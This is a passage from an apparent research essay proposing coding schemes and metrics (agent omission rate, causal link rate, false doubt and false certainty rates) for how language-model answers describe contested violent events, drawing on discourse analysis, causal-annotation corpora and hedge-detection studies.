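5. **Has a thing or an event taken the agent's place?** Shells, bullets, "clashes", "tensions" and "violence" are common examples. This doesn't affect whether the agent is missing, but it records how the answer fills the gap.

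An answer may also name the wrong agent. This factual error needs its own code so that coders don't count it as a success or an omission. If two parties carried out an act together, the reference account should list each party's part as a separate item. Otherwise an answer that blames only the militia for an attack by the militia and the army would get full credit.

Here is how some possible answers about the village would come out. The reference account marks it as settled that the army burned it.

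| Wording | Agent | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The army burned the village." | Stated | None |
| "The village was burned. The army later apologised for the fire." | Recoverable from the next sentence | None |
| "Armed men burned the village." | Missing, because gunmen were also in the area | None |
| "Violence engulfed the village, which burned down." | Missing | Event |
| "The navy burned the village." | Wrong | None |
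| "Many residents fled that spring." | Act not mentioned | Does not apply |

Some evidence suggests that breaking a judgment into steps helps when a model does the coding. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) tested whether models could tell how a news article portrays a person or organisation. The broad roles were protagonist, antagonist and innocent, each divided into finer roles such as "deceiver". On the development data, the best prompt that asked for both levels at once matched the reference labels exactly in 35% of cases. Asking for the broad role first and then the finer one raised the best result to 44%. In the final test, the two-step method got 89.4% of the broad roles right but matched the reference labels exactly in only 34.5% of cases. Although this task differs from finding missing agents, the gap between the broad and fine results is a good reason to use three levels of specificity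 instead of van Leeuwen's full set of categories.

### The agent omission rate

The answers to these questions give a simple measure. Let *M* be the number of acts that an answer mentions and whose agents the reference account marks as settled. Let *D* be the number of those acts for which the agent is neither stated nor recoverable. Then

agent omission rate = *D* / *M*

An act by unidentified gunmen is not counted in *M* or *D*, so a model's score is the same whether it guesses the agent or says the agent is unknown. Acts attributed to the wrong agent are counted in *M* but not in *D*, and researchers should report them separately.

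The unit of coding is the act, not the clause. If an answer opens with "The army attacked the village" and then refers to "the attack" five times, five of the six references lack an agent, but readers would still know who attacked. The omission rate for this act is therefore zero. Van Leeuwen counted references to people, which suits a different purpose. In the *Sydney Morning Herald* article, the writer backgrounded immigrants in 17% of cases when discussing other countries and in 36% when discussing Australian policy. Van Leeuwen warns against making great claims for such statistics, partly because they change with the stages of a writer's argument.

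An answer that mentions no act with a known agent has no omission rate, since *M* is zero. Scoring it as 0% would reward a model for not mentioning such acts. Short answers also produce erratic rates, because an answer that mentions only one such act can only score 0% or 100%. It is safer to add up *D* and *M* over all of a model's answers about an event, calculate the rate for that event, and then average across events.

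The rate covers only the acts that an answer mentions. A second figure gives the share of expected acts that the answer leaves out completely, which van Leeuwen would call radically excluded. An act is expected if specialists writing to the same length would normally include it. The two figures should be kept separate, even though both measure cases where the reader doesn't learn who did something. The following invented results show what would go wrong if they were added together.

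| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected acts with a known agent | 20 | 20 |
| Acts mentioned | 20 | 10 |
| Acts mentioned with the agent missing | 10 | 0 |
| Agent omission rate | 50% | 0% |
| Acts wholly omitted | 0% | 50% |
| Both kinds of omission combined | 50% | 50% |

The combined figure is the same for both models, although Model A's accounts include every act but are vague about half of the agents, while Model B's omit half of the acts and clearly identify the agents in the rest. Readers of Model A's accounts at least know that each act happened and can ask who did it. The remedies also differ, because Model A needs to identify agents more explicitly and Model B needs to include more of the acts.

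Reporting only the agent omission rate would be just as bad. Model A could lower its rate from 50% to 0% by dropping the ten acts whose agents it doesn't name, but its readers would know less than before. Model B's rate may be low because it mentions only the acts that are easy to attribute. Researchers can check this by comparing the two models on the ten acts that both mention.

### What the critics object to

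Some long-standing objections to critical linguistics apply to any attempt to count missing agents. Widdowson (2004), in *Text, Context, Pretext*, argues that people's purpose in reading a text, which he calls a pretext, shapes what they notice in it. He says critical analysts expect to find ideology, so they pick out the passives and nominalizations that seem to confirm it and infer the writer's intentions from the grammar.

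Hummadi and Dhayef (2026), in *A Critical Discourse Analysis of Agency Concealment*, applied van Leeuwen's categories to two speeches from the Munich Security Conference of February 2024, one by Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States, and one by Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They code Harris's sentence "Aleksey Navalny has died in Russia" as suppression, and attribute it to her wish to avoid a confrontation with Russia and to the approaching election. But within a few sentences Harris told the same audience that Russia was responsible for the death. Because the agent is easy to recover, the correct category is backgrounding, and there is no suppression for the proposed motives to explain.

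They also counted 66 cases of concealment in Harris's speech and 39 in Spoljaric's, and concluded that Harris relied on concealment more. But they didn't adjust for the length of the speeches or the number of acts each speaker mentioned, and without one of these adjustments, readers can't tell whether 66 is a lot.

One reply to Widdowson is that better methods can deal with most of the problem. In *Whorf's Children*, a critique from within linguistics, Stubbs (1997) accepts that many of the observations in critical discourse analysis seem correct but asks for comparative and quantitative methods. The five questions partly meet this request. The coder has to examine every act on a list that someone else drew up, including acts that don't fit the pattern, and has to search the whole answer before calling an agent missing. The resulting rate doesn't show why the agent is missing. For a language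 model, that would be a question about its training, not its political interests. The procedure can't prevent a researcher from choosing events that are likely to embarrass a particular model or government, but publishing the rule for choosing events makes this easier to spot.

O'Halloran objects that analysts notice missing agents because they study each clause slowly, which most readers don't do. O'Halloran's *Critical Discourse Analysis and Language Cognition* proposes a model of someone who reads for the gist, based partly on psychologists' evidence about the inferences people make as they read. If readers fill in the agent without effort, leaving it out doesn't mislead them. O'Halloran doesn't conclude that missing agents are harmless, and a later article, *Mystification and social agent absences* (2005), uses texts from a British newspaper campaign about child sex offenders to work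 out which absences would generally mystify readers.

The procedure only partly meets this objection. It gives full credit whenever the text identifies the agent, so it doesn't penalize the harmless passives O'Halloran has in mind. But it ignores what readers already know. Someone who reads that "six million Jews were murdered" will think of Nazi Germany, yet the coder would mark the agent as missing if the answer never mentioned it. Researchers could exempt agents nearly everybody knows, provided they ask some ordinary readers first instead of trusting their own sense of what is obvious. The procedure can also give credit for an agent that readers miss. If the only mention comes eight sentences before the act, the coder will find it, but a person skimming the answer may never make the connection. Recording the distance between the mention and the act lets researchers recalculate the rate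 with a stricter rule, such as counting only agents in the same or an adjacent sentence. Researchers would need experiments on whom people blame to find out which rule best matches how real readers understand the text.

Billig noticed that critical analysts write in the style they warn against. Norman Fairclough, a leading figure in the field, explained that nominalization and the passive "allow the agent of a clause to be deleted". His explanation contains an agentless passive, and it makes the grammatical forms, rather than the people who use them, responsible for deleting the agent. If these forms conceal and distort, the analysts' own arguments must be distorted too. Fairclough (2008) replied to Billig partly with a joke. After using a couple of metaphors, he asked whether he should be doing so, since people often use metaphors to manipulate others. He seems to mean that a form's being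 useful to manipulators is not enough reason to avoid it.

Billig doesn't think the inconsistency refutes the original analysis, any more than failing to live up to a moral standard refutes the standard. He admits that a reader could find plenty of passives in his own article, and concludes that analysts should write better. For anyone measuring omissions, the inconsistency also means that a missing agent is weak evidence of a wish to protect someone, because even scholars who distrust agentless wording use it constantly.

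Billig's main criticism largely doesn't apply to the agent omission rate, because the rate doesn't treat any grammatical form as a fault. It counts a passive only when a known agent can't be found anywhere in the answer. Billig also complains that analysts use "nominalization" for several different things, and his distinctions are useful to coders. In one sense of the word, a writer describes an act in a full clause and later refers back to it with a noun, as in "Police attacked the protesters. The attack lasted an hour." No information is missing there. In another sense, one text has the full clause and a second text, retelling it, has only the noun. The retelling may have lost information, and comparing it with the source will show whether it has. A third sense is a mental process in which the writer thinks of the full clause and then converts it to a noun. Coders have no evidence about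 this process and don't need any.

### Why a count of agents is not a bias score

Counting how often each side appears as the one who acts can't replace a reference account, though it would be much simpler. Models' writing about the war in Ukraine shows why. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) had four models forecast the results of 111 prediction markets, which are questions that traders bet on. They then analysed 444 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. They report that Russia was the grammatical subject 60–66% of the time, though their printed ratios, from 1.39 to 1.96 Russian subjects for each Ukrainian one, come to 58–66%. "Capture" appeared near Russia 143 times and near Ukraine 16 times, and "advance into" appeared near Russia 77 times and never near Ukraine. Khandoga and colleagues regard this as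 a sign of "offense-dominant" framing, which makes Russian success look more likely than it is.

But Russia did invade Ukraine, so an accurate account will often have Russia as the subject of verbs such as "advance" and "capture", and equal counts for the two sides would be surprising. The questions also made Russian subjects more likely. Of the 111 markets, 65 asked whether one side would control a certain city by a certain date, and a model judging whether Russia will take a city can hardly avoid writing about Russian advances. Khandoga and colleagues also ran a version that asked whether Russia would "fail to capture" the city, to check that their forecasting results didn't depend on the wording. That version would be of limited help for the subject counts, because Russia is still the subject. Asking whether Ukraine will hold the city would be a better test.

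A high count doesn't show which side the text favours. "Russia shelled the hospital" and "Russia made rapid gains" each add one to the Russian total, but the first assigns blame and the second suggests success. Someone worried about pro-Russian bias might want more sentences like the first and fewer like the second.

Russia's role as the invader doesn't explain some of Khandoga and colleagues' other counts as easily. The traces contained 60 phrases of the type "if Russia succeeds" and none of the type "if Ukraine succeeds", although only three of the 65 territorial markets ended in favour of capture. The wording of the questions may partly explain even this difference. They present the language counts as an illustration of a likely mechanism. Their main finding, that English-language news pushed the models' forecasts too far towards Russian gains, comes from comparing the forecasts with market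 prices and doesn't depend on these counts.

A count of agents can give the worse account a higher score. Suppose the reference account for a battle lists ten attacks on civilians, eight by the invading army and two by the defenders, and it is settled who carried out each one. Two answers mention all ten attacks.

| | Complete answer | Evasive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invader's attacks with the agent identified | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
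| Defenders' attacks with the agent identified | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Invader's share of the identified agents | 80% | 50% |
| Agent omission rate, invader's attacks | 0% | 75% |
| Agent omission rate, defenders' attacks | 0% | 0% |

The omission rates show that the complete answer treats the two armies alike, while the evasive answer leaves out the invader in six of eight attacks and never leaves out the defenders. Judged by the share of agents instead, the evasive answer looks perfectly balanced and the complete one looks hostile to the invader.

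## Coding what caused what

An answer can name the agent of every act without stating what the acts led to. "The army burned the village in March. That spring, hundreds of families left the district" names every agent, but readers have to infer that the families left because of the fire. This is causal flattening, which Park and colleagues call "Causal Fading". To code it, a researcher needs to know the ways to state a cause in English and how each can become weaker.

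### How English states a cause

| Form | Link stated | Link weakened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal verb | The shelling killed twelve people. | Twelve people died during the shelling. |
| Connective | Families fled because the army burned the village. | Families fled as the army burned the village. |
| Preposition | Twelve people died from the shelling. | Twelve people died amid the shelling. |
| Participial clause | The army closed the road, leading to food shortages. | The army closed the road, with food running short. |

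"Killed" describes the act and the death in one word, so a writer who uses it can't separate them. "Died during the shelling" would also be true of someone who died of a heart attack while it was going on. "As" can mean either "because" or "while". Participial clauses, which post-trained models use heavily, vary the most because the causal link depends on the verb. "Forcing families to flee" states a cause, but "with families fleeing" only indicates that two events happened together.

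A sentence can state a cause and still leave out the agent. "The shelling killed twelve people" links the deaths to the shelling without identifying who fired. Coders therefore need separate codes for agents and causes.

Words for time are the hardest to code because they often imply a cause. Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell (2017), in *The BECauSE Corpus 2.0*, give the example "After I drank some water, I felt much better." They marked 718 cases where wording that can express causation described a relation in time, and judged 255 of them (36%) to be causal as well. A program that always treated "after" as causal, or never did, would make many mistakes.

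### Three collections of causal language

Linguists have built several corpora, or collections of text, in which coders marked causal relations. For the Penn Discourse Treebank, coders labelled the relations between neighbouring clauses or sentences in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Where the writer had used no connective, they inserted one that fitted. The *PDTB Annotation Manual* puts causal and temporal relations in separate classes, and has another category, conjunction, for sentences that only add information. In these terms, causal flattening turns a causal relation into a temporal one or a conjunction.

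The Bank of Effects and Causes Stated Explicitly (BECAuSE) consists mostly of newspaper articles and transcripts of congressional hearings. Its coders marked the words for the cause and the effect, along with a connective, which could be almost any word or phrase that conventionally expresses causation.

The Causal News Corpus is closest in subject to contested events, because its sentences come from news reports about protests. Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal News Corpus*, labelled 3,559 sentences as causal or not. They used five tests, which Dunietz and colleagues also used in a similar form:

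- Could a reader ask why the effect happened and find the answer in the sentence?
- Does the cause come before the effect?
- Would the effect have been less likely without the cause?
- Would the sentence stop making sense if cause and effect changed places?
- Can the sentence be rephrased as "X causes Y"?

The three sets of rules would treat sentences about the village roughly like this:

| Wording | Penn Discourse Treebank | BECauSE 2.0 | Causal News Corpus |
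| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Families fled because the army burned the village. | Causal | Causal | Causal |
| The fire caused panic. | Not marked | Causal | Causal |
| The shelling killed twelve people. | Not marked | Not marked | Probably causal |
| Families fled after the army burned the village. | Temporal, perhaps also causal | Temporal, perhaps also causal | Causal if it passes the tests |
| The army burned the village. Families fled. | Causal if the coder infers it | Not marked | Not marked |

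The Treebank ignores causal verbs because it covers only relations between clauses. BECauSE excludes "kill" because the verb also names the result. That is reasonable for a study of connectives, but a study of massacres needs to include the verb. The Causal News Corpus doesn't count a causal relation when the cause and effect are in separate sentences. Tan and colleagues estimate that this loses between a tenth and a fifth of additional causal examples. The corpus does count conditions, such as a strike that will continue until the employer gives in, which aren't needed for an account of what has already happened.

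BECauSE separates consequences, where a cause naturally produces an effect, from motivations and purposes, where somebody chooses to act for a reason. Motivations and purposes made up nearly 45% of its causal examples. The distinction is worth borrowing because coding motives separately keeps a dispute about why an army burned a village from affecting the score for the deaths in the fire.

Coders agree much more when they look for particular words. On a sample of 260 sentences, two BECauSE coders reached an F1 score of 0.77 for finding causal connectives, where 1 means they marked exactly the same ones. For connectives both had marked, their agreement on the type of causation was 0.70 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the Causal News Corpus, where coders also had to recognise causes that no particular word signals, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar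 measure, was 0.35 overall. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across rounds, even though the coders discussed their disagreements after each round.

Such unsignalled causes are common. *BoschAI @ Causal News Corpus 2023* (2023) reports that 30% of the causal relations in a later version of the corpus have no signal. One of them is "Dissatisfied with the package, workers staged an all-night sit-in." This version contains 2,754 causal relations and also marks the words that express the cause, the effect and any signal, according to *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2023).

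Untrained coders did far worse. Tan and colleagues gave online workers the annotation manual and 50 sentences, half of them causal. The workers' agreement was 0.02, about what chance would produce, and 192 of their 250 votes were for "causal". They may have seen causation in too many sentences, or they may have clicked answers without reading the manual. The trained coders had also disagreed on many of the sentences.

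Coders may agree more when they are told which effect to look for. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), four coders sorted news documents by whether they reported a cause of inflation, and reached an alpha of 0.67. The texts and task differ too much from the protest sentences for a direct comparison, but a reference account gives coders similar help by listing each cause and effect before they read the answer.

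### Episodic and thematic framing

Coding individual links can miss how an answer as a whole explains an event. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic from thematic news stories. An episodic story describes a particular case, such as one family in poverty or one police shooting. A thematic story puts the problem in its wider context, such as government policy or economic conditions.

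Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argues that television relies on episodic stories, which lead viewers to hold private individuals responsible for problems such as poverty and terrorism. He says these stories also obscure what political leaders did or failed to do. Springer and Harwood (2023) describe the experiments behind this claim, which covered crime, poverty and unemployment, but say that earlier research only partly supports the prediction they draw from it. Simmons (2019) tested the idea on a police shooting and found inconclusive results for framing, while respondents' race and ideology made a clearer difference. The episodic version stressed the officer's excellent record, and the thematic version stressed racial differences between the police and the community. Even a clear difference in responses to the two versions might have come from those facts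 rather than the type of story.

Labels for whole texts can also be hard to agree on. For *Framing the News* (2023), two researchers assigned each of 50 headlines one main frame from a list that included attribution of responsibility (here, saying who is to blame for a problem). Some headlines had no single main frame. The researchers' agreement was 0.58, and rose to 0.66 after they discussed their differences.

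A researcher can mark each cause in the reference account as immediate or background, rather than choosing one label. For a police shooting, an immediate cause might be an officer's mistaken belief that a man had a gun, and a background cause might be a new rule that allowed officers to shoot sooner. An answer that gives the immediate causes and none of the background ones is episodic. That may be appropriate if the question was about what happened on a certain afternoon, so episodic framing shouldn't automatically count as a fault. It is informative when a model gives the background causes for one side's killings but not for the other's.

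### The causal link rate

The reference account supplies a list of pairs, each consisting of a settled cause and its effect. Let *P* be the number of pairs for which an answer mentions both the cause and the effect, and let *L* be the number of those pairs for which it states the link. Then

causal link rate = *L* / *P*

An answer gets credit for a causal link if it states the link clearly once, anywhere in the text. If the reference account says that a blockade caused deaths, an answer that says the blockade caused hunger and the hunger caused the deaths also gets credit, because it states every step. "Contributed to" counts as stating a causal link, but "linked to" doesn't, because it doesn't specify the kind of link. If an answer denies a settled link or reverses cause and effect, the coder keeps the pair in *P* and records an error, because this is worse than flattening.

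Coders should give links made with "after", "as", "amid" or "following" a separate code, "suggested". The main rate excludes suggested links from *L*, and a second, broader rate includes them. If two models swap ranks between the two rates, the difference between them depends on whether words about time are read as causal.

Suppose it is settled that a government stopped food deliveries to a region and that hundreds of people starved as a result. Possible answers would come out like this:

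| Wording | Cause | Link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hundreds starved because the government stopped food deliveries." | Mentioned | Stated |
| "Hundreds starved after the government stopped food deliveries." | Mentioned | Suggested |
| "The government stopped food deliveries. Hundreds starved." | Mentioned | Not stated |
| "Hundreds starved." | Dropped | Does not apply |
| "Regional tensions led to hundreds of deaths from hunger." | Replaced | Does not apply |
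| "Drought, bad roads, fighting and the halt in deliveries all contributed to the deaths." | Mentioned in an unweighted list | Stated |

The rate alone does not capture the last three. Dropping a cause removes the pair from *P*, so a model can improve this rate by saying less, just as it can with the agent omission rate. Researchers should publish the number of dropped causes alongside the rate.

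A replaced cause is easy to miss because the sentence looks like a good explanation. "Regional tensions led to hundreds of deaths" contains a causal phrase, so a program that only counted such phrases would score it well. Coders can check whether the wording would fit equally well if the real cause had never happened. "Tensions" would fit a region with plenty of food deliveries. "Restrictions on supplies" is vague but still refers to the government's decision, so the coder should mark that cause as mentioned.

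In an unweighted list, the main cause appears as one item among several. The sentence about drought and bad roads may be true in every part and still mislead if the region had managed earlier droughts without anyone starving. The coder should use this code only if the reference account identifies the main cause. Otherwise the coder would penalise a model for not ranking causes that nobody has been able to rank.

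### Do readers supply the missing link?

Flattening does readers little harm if they automatically connect "The army burned the village" with "Families fled". According to one theory, causality by default, experienced readers start by assuming that two consecutive sentences are causally related.

Torabi Asr and Demberg tested this theory on the Penn Discourse Treebank in *Implicitness of Discourse Relations*. They reasoned that writers leave out connectives that readers can predict. Of the causal relations in the corpus, 65% had no connective, compared with 39% of conjunctions and 25% of relations that put one event before another. This suggests that good writers often leave causes unmarked, so a causal link rate below 100% is normal. But the corpus contains only the unmarked causes that its coders inferred while looking for relations, so it can't show how many an ordinary reader would have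 missed.

Experiments with readers have given mixed results. Torabi Asr and Demberg describe a 1997 study in which Murray asked people to continue a sentence that ended with a full stop, and most wrote a cause or a consequence. In a 1995 study by Millis and colleagues, people read pairs of sentences joined by "because", "and", "after" or a full stop, and then answered a "why" question. They reliably made the causal connection only when they read "because". The relation between those sentences wasn't obvious, which may explain the difference.

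Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, report experiments that varied how much readers knew. One used sentences about everyday events, such as a traffic jam that made a man late, with and without "because" between the effect and its cause. When the sentence included "because", readers spent longer on its end (512 milliseconds against 448), and in a second experiment they were quicker to confirm afterwards that traffic jams cause delays. Noordman and colleagues conclude that readers used this general rule during reading only when the sentence included "because". Readers of the other version may still have connected the jam with the delay without thinking of the general rule, so the experiment doesn't show that they missed the cause.

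When a causal relation was unfamiliar, readers often missed contradictions in the reasoning, even when the text said "because". One text explained that chlorine compounds make good propellants for spray cans because they hardly react with other substances. The researchers added a contradictory statement that a propellant must combine with the product in the can. Of the readers asked to look for possible improvements to such texts, 76% didn't notice the contradiction. Among readers warned that there might be an inconsistency, 45% missed it. In other experiments, experts in economics made causal inferences about subjects such as inflation and exports that people from other fields didn't make, even though both groups knew the terms.

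Studies of history texts point the same way. Voss and Silfies (1996), in *Learning from History Text*, found that what readers learned depended on their prior knowledge when a text didn't spell out causes, and on their reading skill when it did. In *‘It Doesn’t Say’*, twelve middle-school students read a passage from an American history textbook in which causally related clauses stood side by side without a connecting word. Even good readers often answered questions about these clauses incorrectly, and didn't realise that the clauses had caused them any trouble. *Establishing coherence in schoolbook texts* (2014) reports that Dutch secondary students did better on questions about the links between neighbouring sentences when history texts contained connectives.

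The benefit may depend on how difficult the text is. *Effects of causal text revisions on more and less skilled readers* reports that clearer causal structure helped both groups of readers with a difficult history text but not with an easy one. Those revisions also put events in order and made people's goals explicit, so the improvement can't be attributed to connectives alone.

The objection is therefore fairly strong for familiar links, such as between a fire and the flight of the people whose homes burned, but weak for links that readers can't easily guess, such as between a change in grain quotas and a famine a year later. People who ask an assistant about an event often know little about it, so they are more like the readers who needed the causes spelled out. Researchers can allow for this by showing each cause and effect as two separate sentences to a few people unfamiliar with the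 event and asking them why the effect happened. They can then report the causal link rate separately for the pairs that most of these readers connected and for the rest.

Readers can also infer a cause that the evidence doesn't support. "Protesters threw stones. Soldiers opened fire" suggests that the soldiers fired because of the stones. If the parties dispute that, the writer has suggested one side's explanation without stating it. Coders should record suggested causes, whether disputed or settled.

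### Causes that historians dispute

Historians may agree on what happened but disagree about what caused it. Historians of the Holodomor broadly accept that Soviet grain seizures were a major cause of the mass starvation, but they disagree about how much a poor harvest contributed and whether Stalin's government intended to destroy Ukrainians as a nation. A reference account that recorded only "Soviet policy caused the famine" and marked it as settled would leave out these disagreements, but if it marked the whole explanation as disputed, an answer could omit the seizures without penalty.

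The account should therefore record separately whether something was a cause, how much it mattered compared with other causes, and, where relevant, whether anyone intended the result. Courts and inquiries can often settle who fired a shot, but they seldom decide how much a harvest contributed to a famine. For such questions, researchers could ask several historians from different schools of thought to mark each causal claim independently. They would treat a cause as settled if all the historians accepted it, and a ranking of causes as settled if all the historians gave the same order.

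Disputed pairs don't belong in *P*. If they were included, coders would penalize an answer such as "historians disagree about whether the government intended the deaths" for not stating a link, and reward an answer that picked a side. As with other disputed items, coders should check whether the answer gives the main competing explanations and presents them as competing. Perfetti and colleagues gave college students differing accounts of how the United States acquired the Panama Canal, and report that the students grappled with questions of interpretation, so there is little reason to hide such disagreements for the reader's sake.

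The reverse error, adding doubt to a settled causal link, also needs a code. An answer that says "some historians believe the grain seizures played a part in the famine" includes the cause, the effect and the link between them, but it expresses doubt that the evidence doesn't support. Without a separate code, a model could score perfectly on causes by attributing every causal claim to "some historians".

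## Coding hedges and the sources of claims

A phrase such as "some historians believe" can be accurate or misleading, so a coder has to identify what an answer presents as doubtful and then compare that with the reference account. Linguists' schemes for coding hedges help with the first step. Together, they record which words signal doubt, how much of the sentence is in doubt, who doubts it and how strongly.

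### What hedging schemes record

In linguistics, a hedge's cue is the wording that signals it, and its scope is the words it applies to. For *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) had two linguists mark both in more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports and biology articles. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of", and the scope runs from there to the end of the sentence. The thickening is outside the scope, so the radiologist is sure of it and unsure only about the cystitis.

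The scope of a hedge matters just as much in accounts of violence. In "The army burned the village, possibly in revenge", "possibly" applies only to the motive. A coder who marked the whole sentence as hedged would record a doubt about the army's responsibility that the writer never expressed.

Hedges also serve different purposes. Ken Hyland's *Writing without conviction?* (1996), a study of science research articles, sorts them into categories that other linguists still use:

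- Attribute hedges limit how exactly a description fits, as in "About forty soldiers burned the village."
- Reliability hedges say how likely a claim is to be true, as in "The army probably burned the village."
- Writer-oriented hedges put some distance between the writer and the claim, as in "The evidence suggests that the army burned the village."
- Reader-oriented hedges leave room for readers to disagree, as in "In my view, the army burned the village."

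Coders need to separate attribute hedges from other hedges, because a phrase like "about forty soldiers" is imprecise about a number but expresses no doubt about who burned the village. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012), two people labeled sentences as certain or uncertain and disagreed about whether "more than threefold" made a sentence uncertain. Hyland also describes hedging without hedge words, where writers mention gaps in knowledge or the limits of their method. "Few records survive from that spring" would hedge an account of the burning in this way, and a search for cue words would miss it.

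*FactBank 1.0* (2009), a set of 208 newswire and broadcast news reports, is the best model for coding whose doubt a hedge expresses and how strong that doubt is. *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) explains the scheme. Coders decide whether the text presents each event as certain, probable or possible, and as happening or not happening. If a source takes no position, they mark it as uncommitted.

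Each event gets a separate value for every source. In one report, Slobodan Milosevic's son "said Tuesday that the former Yugoslav president had been murdered". The son presents the murder as certain, but the reporter is uncommitted. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (2022) applies this kind of coding to political text. In one of its examples, *Congressional Quarterly* suggests that the Republican senator Mitch McConnell made a statement. The magazine is coded as fairly sure that he made it and uncommitted about whether it was true.

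Saurí and Pustejovsky gave their coders simple tests for the degrees of certainty. If a sentence presents an event as certain, adding "but it's possible that it didn't happen" produces a contradiction. If it presents the event as probable, that addition makes sense, but "it probably didn't happen" still produces a contradiction. If it presents the event as merely possible, both additions make sense. Two coders using these tests reached a kappa of 0.82. An earlier study with five levels of certainty reached only 0.15, then 0.41 after its author made the instructions stricter. The two studies used different categories, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. Some later researchers merged "probable" and "possible" because people find them hard to tell apart. For contested events, the test for certainty is the most important, since it shows whether an answer expresses any doubt.

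### What fails when the schemes move to political history

Researchers built most of these schemes for science or encyclopaedias, and newer ones such as *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025) are still for scientific articles. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports a contest in which 23 teams built programs to detect hedges in both kinds of text. The best F1 scores for finding uncertain sentences were 86.4 out of 100 in biology articles and 60.2 in Wikipedia. Marking the exact cue and scope was much harder, with a best score of 57.3 in biology articles. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) have since improved on the Wikipedia score in *You should probably read this*.

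The Wikipedia part of the contest covered "weasel words", which make a vague or unsupported statement seem important. The list of typical cues includes "possibly" and "allegedly", but also "clearly", which expresses more certainty, "legendary", which is praise, and "many", which is a vague quantity. "Many villagers died" may be the most accurate thing anyone can write if nobody counted the dead. Farkas and colleagues say that context can justify any of these words. However, their coders didn't mark the scope of cues in Wikipedia and treated a whole sentence as uncertain if it contained one cue. A sentence that names an undisputed perpetrator and gives a disputed death toll would therefore get a single label for both claims.

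Cue words from medicine and biology change meaning in other texts, and sometimes between those two fields. Vincze and colleagues found that "or" expressed uncertainty in 98% of its uses in radiology reports, where doctors list possible diagnoses, but in only 9% of its uses in biology abstracts. In a history of a siege, "villagers could not leave" contains the cue "could" but expresses no doubt. A program that ignores capitalization may also count the month "May" as a hedge.

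Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy a hedge detector loses when it is used on news. They trained one on the biology sentences from the contest, where it scored 87.8. On newspaper articles about genetically modified food, it scored 57. That score comes from only 78 sentences, and these were the easier ones, because the researchers kept only those that both human coders had labelled the same way. Adding the Wikipedia sentences to the training data made the detector worse, because it then flagged nearly everything. A version they adjusted to suit the new texts tended to flag long sentences by mistake, probably because a long sentence has more chances to contain a cue. The sentences it wrongly flagged averaged 35 words, while the hedged sentences it missed averaged 22. With such a detector, a model that writes long sentences could look more cautious than it is. Current language models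 are far better at reading context than this 2012 program, but they need instructions written for the new subject.

Scientists also hedge for social reasons. Hyland describes hedges as a way to show "diplomatic deference to the views of colleagues". Colleagues know how to read these hedges, but someone who asks an assistant about a massacre may take "the evidence suggests that soldiers fired" to mean that nobody really knows.

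FactBank's scheme transfers best because its texts are news. Like the others, it records how certain the text sounds but not whether that certainty is right.

### Two error rates

A raw count of hedges means little without a reference account. "Perhaps 200 people died" and "Perhaps the army killed them" each count as one hedge, even if only the death toll is in doubt.

Stating a disputed claim as fact is as serious an error as hedging a settled one. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied Wikipedia edits meant to remove bias. They use the term epistemological bias for cases where a writer either casts doubt on something generally accepted or takes for granted something that isn't. These two errors need separate rates.

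Let *S* be the number of settled items in the reference account that an answer mentions, and let *H* be the number of those that it hedges. Let *Q* be the number of disputed items that it mentions, and let *B* be the number of those that it states flatly, with no hedge, no source and no competing claim. Then

false doubt rate = *H* / *S*

false certainty rate = *B* / *Q*

Suppose four answers each mention six settled items and four disputed ones.

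| Answer | Hedges | False doubt rate | False certainty rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges only the disputed items | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Hedges four of the settled items | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| Hedges everything | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Hedges nothing | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The best and worst answers contain the same number of hedges, so counting hedges would not distinguish them. Averaging the two rates would also be a mistake, because an answer that hedges everything and an answer that hedges nothing would both get 50%.

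A flat denial of a disputed item counts towards *B*, since "The commander did not order the burning" takes a side just as much as "The commander ordered the burning." A flat denial of a settled item is a factual error and needs its own code. If an answer states a settled item flatly in one place and hedges it in another, the coder should mark the item as mixed, and researchers can calculate the rate with and without mixed items.

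One hedge can cover both a settled item and a disputed one. Suppose it is settled that the army killed people but the number is disputed, and an answer says "The army may have killed as many as 300 people." The coder can apply the test for certainty by adding "but it's possible that the army killed nobody". The result makes sense, so the answer has hedged the settled killing, and the coder adds that item to *H*. The same addition would contradict "The army killed between 100 and 300 people", so the doubt in that sentence covers only the number.

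Comparing the rates for different parties can reveal a slant that an overall rate hides. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list 38 ways a model can favour one side while sounding objective. One is to hedge facts that are inconvenient for that side while stating convenient ones without qualification. To detect such slant, they give a model the same request about paired subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and have a second model score how differently the first treats the two.

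Phan and colleagues' balance score doesn't depend on deciding what is settled, so a model can raise it by being equally evasive about everyone. They recognise this and also score helpfulness, and their proposed training method rewards both. When they added a public system prompt (standing instructions) about even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. When hedges are checked against a reference account, a model that hedges everything gets the worst possible false doubt rate for both sides.

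### "Police said"

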